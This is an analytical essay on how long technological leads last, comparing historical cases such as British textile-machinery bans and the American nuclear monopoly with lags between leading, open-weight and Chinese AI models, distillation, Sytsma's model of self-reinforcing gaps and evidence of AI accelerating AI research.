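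The 45-year average is a poor guide to how long a lead lasts between close rivals. It counts from the invention, which even the leading country may have taken years to adopt, and it includes many poor countries that were never competing for the lead.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this research to 31 technologies, including recent ones. The table shows some of its average lags.

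| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Lags have clearly become shorter, but the latest figures exaggerate the change. The 4G data end in 2023, so they could not show a lag of more than 14 years, and the average leaves out countries without 4G. Solar power shows that a modern technology can still spread slowly if it is expensive or needs a lot of new equipment.

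Countries can also adopt a technology without using it widely. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that poor countries' adoption lags had moved closer to those of rich countries over the past two centuries, while the gap in use had widened. In Fink and colleagues' data, this gap begins to close with mobile networks, but those figures count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

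In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrink by about 4 percent a year. This rate corresponds to a λ of −0.04 in the gap equation and halves a gap in about 17 years. The gaps closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But countries ranked in much the same order for one technology as for another, so a country can lose its lead in each technology and still stay ahead overall by adopting the next one early.

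### Britain's bans on machinery and emigration

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and it tried to stop others from learning how. A 1718 law forbade skilled workers to go abroad and ordered those who had already left to return, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. Parliament later banned the export of textile machinery, and in the 1780s it extended the bans to tools for making metal goods, paper, glass and pottery. An official notice in The Gazette warned that the penalties also applied to models and plans. A ship's captain who loaded banned goods for export could face the same punishment as their owner.

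Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, used government records to study how these laws worked between 1780 and 1843. He concluded that they became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, even though the officials in charge were ingenious. Some workers lied about their trade. Samuel Mearbeck wrote to his mother in 1817 that customs officers in Boston had asked whether he swore a false oath to get out of England with his cutlery tools. He answered with a line of poetry that blamed whoever had demanded the oath.

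A worker could take a technology abroad without bringing any tools. Samuel Slater had memorized the design of Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines when he left England in 1789. Within about a year he had machines of this kind running in Rhode Island, in what became the first successful cotton-spinning mill in the United States.

The bans also hurt people in Britain. The mathematician Charles Babbage, in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, complained that the bans sacrificed the interests of machine makers. In 1824 Parliament allowed skilled workers to leave the country. It kept the ban on exporting many machines until 1843, but let officials license exceptions.

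Britain's lead lasted much longer than the bans. The United States did not overtake Britain in output per person until around 1900, more than a century after Slater left. Secrecy can't explain the last decades of that lead, when British firms were free to sell their best machines to anyone. Ding's explanation that Britain had more skilled mechanics fits better, because a country that bought a British machine still had to train people to maintain and improve it.

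### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted about four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. Knowing that a bomb was possible helped the Soviet Union, as did its spies. As late as July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought that mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

American restraint was only part of the reason the monopoly did not lead to world domination. For most of those four years the United States had too few bombs. It had nine in the middle of 1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in the middle of 1948. A team of 39 men needed two days to assemble one, and only about thirty bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender,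 or stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

America's monopoly on the atomic bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from blocking the roads and railways to West Berlin in June 1948. President Truman supplied the city by air instead of openly threatening to use the bomb. Using it would have killed huge numbers of civilians and started another war just after the last one, probably harming America's European allies. The bomb may have discouraged a Soviet invasion of western Europe, but nobody knows whether the Soviet leaders wanted to invade.

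The United States kept a far larger nuclear stockpile than the Soviet Union until well into the 1960s. This lead became less useful as the Soviet Union gained enough bombs to do terrible damage in return.

### Two leads that lasted

Samsung kept a lead in DRAM, the main type of computer memory, even though the technology changed every few years. It began as a follower in the 1980s and became the largest producer in 1992. Lieberman and Montgomery explain that Samsung was then first with one generation of chips after another. While it had little competition, it could charge high prices, and it spent the profits on developing the next generation. Samsung had first needed a lot of money from outside the memory business to build up the necessary skills.

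Lieberman and Montgomery wrote in 2012 that "all advantages erode." Samsung led in computer memory for more than thirty years, until its Korean rival SK Hynix passed it in early 2025 by selling more of the fast memory that AI chips need.

ASML leads in lithography, the use of light to print circuits onto chips. The company started in 1984, after American and Japanese firms had established the market. It pulled ahead by developing machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print smaller details because its wavelength is very short. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until about 2019. For years afterwards, no other company sold these machines.

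Patents were only a small part of what protected ASML. The machines need extraordinarily smooth mirrors, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss. Much of the knowledge needed to build the machines is spread among hundreds of other suppliers, so a rival that hired a few ASML engineers would still lack most of it. Development also took so long and cost so much that Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC helped pay for it. Only a few companies in the world buy the machines, so a second manufacturer would struggle to earn back its costs. Governments have added to this protection by restricting sales to China.

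### How far AI and genetics resemble these cases

Some parts of the AI industry resemble British textiles, and others resemble ASML. Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, as Slater did. Slater had to rebuild his machines, but a thief who copied a model's trained parameters would have the finished product. A follower that couldn't buy the most advanced AI chips would find them much harder to copy, because making them requires ASML's machines.

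AI also changes quickly, which usually hurts pioneers. However, the change that Gomez and colleagues studied came from outside the mobile phone companies and was available to all of them. If the leading AI developer creates each new generation itself, Samsung is a better comparison. The leader could then use the income from one model to develop the next, although it would still need to be first each time.

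The United States needed years to build a useful stockpile of atomic bombs, but a developer with enough hardware could copy a new AI model immediately. Fear of retaliation and concern for allies could still restrain a government with a large lead in AI.

None of these technologies could do research by itself. Machine tools came closest, because nineteenth-century engineers used them to make parts for better machine tools. Britain was ahead in machine tools for decades and still lost its lead, but people had to design every improvement. If AI could do that work, how quickly past gaps closed might be a poor guide to how long a lead in AI would last.

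The figures on market share are of little use for genetic enhancement, because a country can't replace its working population the way a customer replaces a razor or a copier. The difference between adopting a technology and using it widely is more relevant, as the uneven use of IVF suggests. Children take about twenty years to grow up, and none of the historical cases includes a comparable delay, so even a country that copied the method quickly would catch up more slowly than past followers did.

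The best test for AI would be to track several developers with similar amounts of compute as AI took over more of their research. Earlier technological leads would be a poor guide to AI if the leader moved further ahead in both time and capability over several generations of models, but a useful one if followers kept closing the gap at the usual rate even after AI was doing most of the research. A single impressive model would be weak evidence of a lasting lead, because pioneers often look strong at first.

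For genetics, researchers could compare how large a share of births involves selection in countries that started early and in those that started late. If late starters reached the leader's share within five or ten years, the technology would be spreading like recent digital ones. If most were still far behind after thirty years, it would be spreading more like electricity. The comparison would not measure how much the selected children had gained.

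## How quickly rivals catch up in AI

By most estimates from 2026, the best open-weight models are four to ten months behind the best *closed models*, which people can use only through the maker's service. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about as much. The two comparisons involve many of the same models, because American companies make the leading closed models and Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight ones.

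A lag can mean how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or how long the follower will take to get to where the leader is now. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. Suppose the leader is *G* points ahead on some scale and gains *a* points a year, while the follower gains *b*:

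backward-looking gap = G / a

forward-looking gap = G / b

If the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 14 a year while the follower gains 10, the leader was at the follower's level about 7 months ago, but the follower needs nearly 10 months to reach the leader's present level. Published figures are usually of the first kind, because measuring how long ago the leader was at the follower's level requires no forecast. When the leader is improving faster, these figures understate how long the follower will take.

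### Open-weight and closed models

The research group Epoch AI compares models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Roughly, it assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If *s* is 0.1, a model whose capability is 8 points above the difficulty scores 69 percent. Epoch AI fits all the values together to the known scores, which lets it rank models that have not taken all the same tests. Since September 2024, the best models have gained about 14 points a year, according to Epoch.

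Epoch measured how far the best open-weight models trailed the best model in the world. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The delay averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

The four-month figure is generous to the follower because it only requires the leading model to be "not clearly better". Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher at least 5 percent of the time. If the open-weight model must have the higher actual score, the delay rises to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which the leaders take almost seven months to gain at their usual pace. OpenAI needed eight and a half months for a similar gain, from GPT-5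 to GPT-5.5.

Private tests also show longer delays. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are secret. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and makers of open-weight models may do this more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs.

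The gap in hacking ability may have narrowed. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. The institute had previously found a lag of six to ten months for earlier models.

### American and Chinese models

Epoch AI found that every model to lead its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. In May 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. CAISI based its estimate on nine benchmarks, including two that the developers could not have trained on.

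Two months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and some people thought China had caught up. Estimates by scaling01 show that whether it had depends heavily on the measure used.

| Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, weighted towards short coding and office tasks | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| ECI, from preliminary results | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Forecast time for Moonshot to match Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 | 8.6 |

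Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than at everyday programming. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in software that runs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

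In October 2026 its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Yet by early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The article also reports that the model took only 93 days to match an American one on a different index.

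A follower can be only a short time behind and still score far below the leader, because the model it matches may not be the best one. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

Gaps in percent are harder to interpret. Abiri's figure of 2 percent came from early 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record. Abiri's earlier figure was lower, so these figures can't all measure the same thing. A small gap in scores can also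 hide a large difference in reliability. If one model gets 97 percent of answers right and another 94 percent, the second makes twice as many mistakes.

### What has changed since DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind, four months later. Epoch estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and guesses that OpenAI's o1, which R1 resembled, took ten times as many.

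*How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then. One likely reason is that reasoning was a new method that gave large gains for little computing power, and the leaders had only begun to exploit it. They soon made further gains. On the ECI, even DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 only about equalled o1, while OpenAI's next model, o3, was already about 5 points ahead.

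Test scores may exaggerate how much R1 mattered to users. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. So followers may have become much more useful without getting any closer to the leaders.

The measured delays since R1 have risen and fallen without a clear trend, so λ in the gap equation has been close to zero for AI makers. Followers have kept pace with the leaders, which is more than most pioneers' rivals manage at first, but they have not closed the remaining gap. The same lag matters more when progress is fast. scaling01 reports that the length of programming task a leading model can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader seven months ahead has models that can complete tasks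 more than three times as long as its followers' models can.

The delay may now be growing. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, is behind schedule with its next flagship, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months, which would still be well short of the fourteen-month maximum since 2023.

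### How followers keep up

Copying closes a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses this condition to examine whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete.

Published research lets followers skip some of the work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information about it. Just knowing that something is possible can also help, as it did with the Soviet atomic bomb. But a follower that understands a new method immediately may still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps working during those months. Leaders also read the followers' papers. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, still use more computing power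 for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research.

Researchers who change jobs take ideas to the leader as well as to its rivals. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Between the United States and China, these moves probably help the leader more.

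Followers gain most from *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it indefinitely.

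Distillation copies some abilities better than others. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84. On a test of advanced science questions, the same two models scored 62 and 34 percent, compared with R1's 72. Epoch concludes that distillation could cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

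An American official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, data and algorithms mattered too. Z.ai's delay offers some evidence for the American view, since a person familiar with the matter blamed it partly on better safeguards against distillation. But new limits on computing power arrived at nearly the same time, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

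A follower that relies on distillation also has trouble overtaking the leader, because it learns from models that already exist. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Epoch thinks a follower could take the lead only through its own discoveries, and sees no reason to expect developers with less computing power to make discoveries faster.

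Costs are falling for everyone. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold fall and much faster than the average. At 13-fold a year, someone with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford the leader's present performance in about eleven months:

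ln 10 / ln 13 ≈ 0.9 years

By the time falling costs let rivals afford a model as good as the leader's current one, the leader's larger budget would buy a better one. Falling costs therefore mostly help users who only need a model that is good enough.

### What public comparisons miss

Developers use their best models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations, and the public first got a comparable model, Fable 5, in June. Dating this level of ability from the public release would place it three and a half months late. Chinese developers also test their models privately, so only the difference between the two delays biases the comparison. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States might add a month.

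The ECI only includes models with enough public results, which matters most when a developer holds back an unusually good one. UK AISI counted the advances in hacking by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it had seen. scaling01 estimated from Anthropic's figures that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI (range 158 to 166). Kimi K3, released three months later, scored about 156. Limiting access also keeps rivals from training on a model's answers, at least until the developer sells something similar.

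Comparisons of models also leave out how much hardware each side has to run them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its survey of AI supercomputers, and China had 15 percent. The survey covered only a small part of the world's total and dates from early 2025. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described China's computing deficit in June 2026 as large and growing.

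The differences between firms are larger still. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about eleven times as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 on the ECI less than six months later. A developer can thus come close to an older American model with much less computing power than was used to train it.

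How much work a country's AI can do also depends on its hardware and on how many tokens (pieces of text) its model needs for each task. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's hardware and its model needs 1.7 times as many tokens for each task. If each token takes the same computing power on both sides, the follower gets about one-seventeenth as much work done, even if both models have the same score. A country whose AI is only a few months behind in quality could therefore be much further behind in the total work its AI can do.

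### Whether early users keep an edge

A firm that uses AI before its competitors may gain little lasting advantage, because they can soon rent similar AI. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate work does not need the smartest model. In July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds, were all Chinese and open-weight. That ranking overstates their share of the market, because most people who use Claude, for example, don't go through OpenRouter. But it does show that many developers will accept a model some months behind the best if it is cheaper.

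Waiting can also save money. If the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold in a year, work that costs an early adopter $1.3 million will cost a firm that starts a year later $100,000. The early adopter has to earn or learn enough in that year to make up the difference.

Software is a good place to look for such gains because programmers adopted AI early. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A firm that writes nearly three times as much code has little advantage over its rivals if it releases only 30 percent more software and customers don't want the extra.

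*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is better evidence that a determined firm can change how it works, but it cannot show whether the firm gained on its competitors, who could give the same order.

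An older study found more lasting benefits. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used employees' résumés to identify American firms that had hired many AI specialists during the 2010s. These firms grew faster in sales and employment, mainly by creating new products, and the largest firms benefited most. But they had to build their own AI, and their rivals could not rent an equally good system by the hour, as rivals can now.

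A late adopter can't rent the early adopter's experience. Employees need to learn which tasks to hand over, and managers have to reorganise the work around them, as factories did when they adopted electric motors. A firm's own records of past jobs may also help it use AI better than a rival with the same model. These advantages could last several years if rivals are slow to reorganise, but no study of rented AI has run long enough to show that they last for decades. Staff can also take their experience to a competitor.

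### How to tell whether the gaps are widening

Faster progress alone could widen the gap in ECI points, even if followers stayed the same number of months behind, as with the two cars on Kokotajlo's ramp. If the delay in months also grew from one generation of models to the next, followers would be losing their ability to copy.

The longest Chinese lag that Epoch has recorded since 2023 is fourteen months. If no Chinese model reaches Claude Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 by June 2027, the delay will be longer than that. Two or three such delays in a row would be much stronger evidence of a growing lag than one would.

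Tests of how quickly rivals catch up should use secret questions and date each model from the day its developers begin using it. Governments could ask companies for that date without publishing it. They would also need to know how many copies each side can run.

To test whether early users of AI keep their lead, researchers could compare firms in the same industry that adopted it a few years apart, and keep following them after both groups had equally good models. If the early adopters' lead in profit or output per worker kept growing, they would have gained something that the late adopters could not get just by paying for equally good models.

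## Whether a lead feeds its own growth

Followers in AI have stayed roughly the same number of months behind the leaders since 2023. They would start to fall further behind if being ahead helped the leaders move faster. Sytsma's RAND model, from February 2026, shows when that would happen. It tracks one economy's lead over another in technology, AI use, hardware and income, where AI in both can do any job people can.

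### How the gaps affect one another

Each gap is again the natural logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much.

The technology gap, *X*, is the difference in how much an hour of work produces, whether a person or an AI does the work. The deployment gap, *Z*, is the difference in how much labour each economy has, counting both people and AI workers. Suppose the leader has one AI worker for every person and the follower has one for every two people. If an AI worker does as much as one person, the leader has 33 percent more labour. If it does as much as 16 people, the top of Sytsma's range, the leader has 89 percent more. The hardware gap, *H*, covers chips, data centres and electricity. The gap in income per person is *Y*.

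After the leader's initial head start, the gaps change like this:

dX/dt = λx·X + β·E

dZ/dt = λz·Z + ρ·X − τ·(Z − H)

dH/dt = λh·H + μ·Y

*E* is the deployment gap that the hardware can support. It equals *Z* when hardware is plentiful and *H* when hardware is scarce, meaning that *Z* is larger than *H*. The term with τ applies only when hardware is scarce.

Like the λ in the gap equation, each of the three λs is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink on its own. Sytsma always makes λz and λh negative, because followers can learn to use AI and build data centres, but he lets λx take either sign. The other letters connect the gaps. β (beta) is learning by doing, or how much AI improves through wide use. ρ (rho) is how much improvements in AI encourage wider use, μ (mu) is how much extra income goes into hardware, and τ (tau) is how strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment.

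Income depends partly on how quickly firms invest in the machines and buildings that go with better technology. If they invest quickly, the income gap is *X* + *E*. If they invest slowly, it starts at 70 percent of that, and half of the remaining difference takes another 8 to 14 years to appear. Slow investment therefore delays the widening of the income gap, but it can't stop the technology gap from widening.

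### Three ways a gap can widen itself

In an intelligence explosion, λx is positive, because the leader's better AI speeds up its own research by more than copying helps the follower. Any positive value makes the gaps diverge, whatever values the other parameters take within Sytsma's ranges, but the size of λx greatly affects how fast. A technology gap would take 69 years to double by itself if λx were 0.01, and about 17 months if it were 0.5.

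The deployment flywheel, in which wide use improves AI and better AI encourages wider use, can work even if AI does not improve itself. With plentiful hardware and a negative λx, the gaps grow if

βρ > λxλz

Suppose λx is −0.14, λz is −0.20, and β and ρ are both 0.15. A deployment gap of 1 can sustain a technology gap of 0.15/0.14, or 1.07, because at that size learning adds as much to the gap as copying removes. A technology gap of 1.07 can sustain a deployment gap of 1.07 × 0.15/0.20, or 0.80. This is smaller than the original deployment gap of 1, so both gaps shrink. If β and ρ are 0.20, the same calculation gives a deployment gap of 1.43, and both gaps grow.

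| β and ρ | βρ | λxλz | Long-run effect on the log gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.028 | Halves every 41 years |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.028 | Doubles every 21.5 years |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.028 | Doubles every 2 years |

The first two rows fall on opposite sides of Sytsma's line between convergence and decisive economic advantage, but a government might struggle to tell them apart. In the first row, the lead shrinks so slowly that it would last longer than most political careers. In the second, a leader who starts 10 percent ahead is only 21 percent ahead after 21.5 years. The loop is alarming only if it is well past the line, as in the third row.

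The third route runs through hardware. A richer country can afford more data centres, which let it run more AI, learn more from it and become richer still. When hardware is scarce and investment is fast, the gaps grow if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Scarce hardware can shrink a lead that would otherwise grow. In one of Sytsma's examples, all three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, these values easily satisfy the flywheel condition, and the log gap would double about every five years. With scarce hardware, the leader can't deploy its better AI fast enough, and the log gap would halve about every 32 years.

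But scarcity protects a leader that spends enough of its extra income on hardware. Sytsma's lowest value for μ, 0.003, roughly matches the share of world output that went into cloud computing infrastructure in 2025. His highest, 0.1, represents a wartime effort costing 10 percent of output. If λx is −0.14 and λh is −0.20, the gaps grow at the wartime level if β exceeds 0.14. At the 2025 level, β would have to exceed 9, but Sytsma considers values only up to 1. To pull away through hardware alone, a country would therefore have to spend a much larger share of its income on it than countries did in 2025, unless rivals were very slow to copy its technology.

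AI companies spend a far larger share of their income on hardware than countries do, so the loop may be stronger among them. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 that he covers, it was growing eightfold a year. He expects this revenue to pay for more computing power. However, a follower can buy computing power without earning the money first if investors will lend to it or buy its shares.

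### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Firms invested quickly in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

About 21 percent of the runs converged. In another 28 percent, the economies were diverging, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. The remaining 51 percent reached a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. The table gives the share of runs that reached this gap.

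| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The share of runs that converged stayed between 20 and 24 percent in all eight groups, regardless of the length of the head start. A longer head start made widening gaps reach extreme levels sooner, but it did not widen gaps that would otherwise have closed.

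Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive λx. The hardware loop produced another 80 and the flywheel only two. The flywheel rarely acted alone because a leader that spread AI quickly soon ran short of hardware, and its lead then depended on buying more. In his essay on the model, Sytsma reports that runs with an intelligence explosion typically took about ten years to reach a hundredfold gap, though some took only three. Runs without one typically took 14.5 years.

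The 96 percent figure exaggerates the importance of self-improving AI because Sytsma counts an intelligence explosion as present whenever λx is above zero. A run with λx at 0.01 would count, even though learning by doing and spending on hardware must have caused nearly all the growth.

### How the chosen ranges shaped the results

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Since 62.5 percent of that range is above zero, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs used a positive λx, which builds in the assumption that a technology gap widens itself. About 78 percent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave a positive λx only a 10 percent chance would expect a hundredfold gap in about 13 percent of cases rather than 51 percent.

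The ranges for learning by doing and wider use also favour divergence. Sytsma had no data for β or ρ, so he drew both uniformly from 0 to 1. If λx is −0.14 and λz is −0.20, 87 percent of the possible pairs of β and ρ satisfy the flywheel condition. He also allowed some very large head starts. At the top of the range, two years of outside advantage make the leader's technology about seven times as productive as the follower's before the loops take over.

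The shares are therefore not probabilities, and Sytsma says they are not forecasts. He checked several other choices. Counting a fiftyfold gap instead of a hundredfold one, for example, raised the share of qualifying runs by only about one percentage point. But the result depends most on the range for λx, which he did not vary in those checks.

Studies of how fast corporate research goes out of date usually assume about 15 percent a year, which gives some support to the lower end of that range. For the upper end, Sytsma used work by Eth and Davidson (2025) on whether AI that automates software research could set off an intelligence explosion without new hardware. In his account, recent improvements in AI software have had as much effect as doubling computing power every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Eth and Davidson think automating the research could make this progress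 three to six times as fast.

Sytsma assumed that it would become four times as fast, that half of software progress would matter to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed would survive copying by rivals:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounded this down to 0.5. The weakest number here is the quarter of the extra speed that he assumed would survive, because it depends on how much rivals can copy. If only a twentieth survived, the upper end would be about 0.1, and 25 percent of the draws would be positive instead of 62.5 percent.

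Using this figure as λx has another problem. In the calculation, the log gap grows by a fixed amount each year while only the leader has automated its research, whereas in the model λx multiplies the existing gap, so a wider gap grows faster. The difference matters if the follower soon automates too. If the follower automated six months after the leader, fixed growth of 0.53 a year would put the leader about 30 percent further ahead, and the gap would then stop growing, as in Latham-Proença's model. With a constant λx of 0.5, the gap would keep growing at an increasing rate.

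As Sytsma notes, the gap would eventually stop growing if followers tried harder as they fell further behind. Fewer combinations of values would then lead to any divergence. Suppose λx starts at 0.10 and falls by 0.05 for every unit of the log gap. The technology gap would then stop widening by itself at a log gap of 2, when the leader was 7.4 times as productive as the follower.

He also considered the case where AI cannot replace people in every job. Extra AI then adds less to an economy's labour while people still do much of the work. This weakens the loops that depend on deployment, but it does not affect an intelligence explosion, because λx comes from research.

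### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

λx could become positive only if AI made AI research faster, and evidence from two of the leading companies suggests that it does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's AI agents worked 3.1 days for every day worked by its human research staff. Before June, they had worked less than one. An agent can spend hours on something useless, however, so running time says little about results.

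OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives a better measure. In October, agents finished without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and probably keep many of the hardest for themselves.

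In the six months to July, people still stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI's agents did very little high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

Faster work on separate tasks may not add up to faster progress, so the best evidence comes from a study of progress itself. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that, on tasks with clear instructions, the company's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80 percent of this acceleration to AI, though it says the figure is very uncertain.

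*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes several weaknesses in the study. The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it may not apply to messier work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80 percent.

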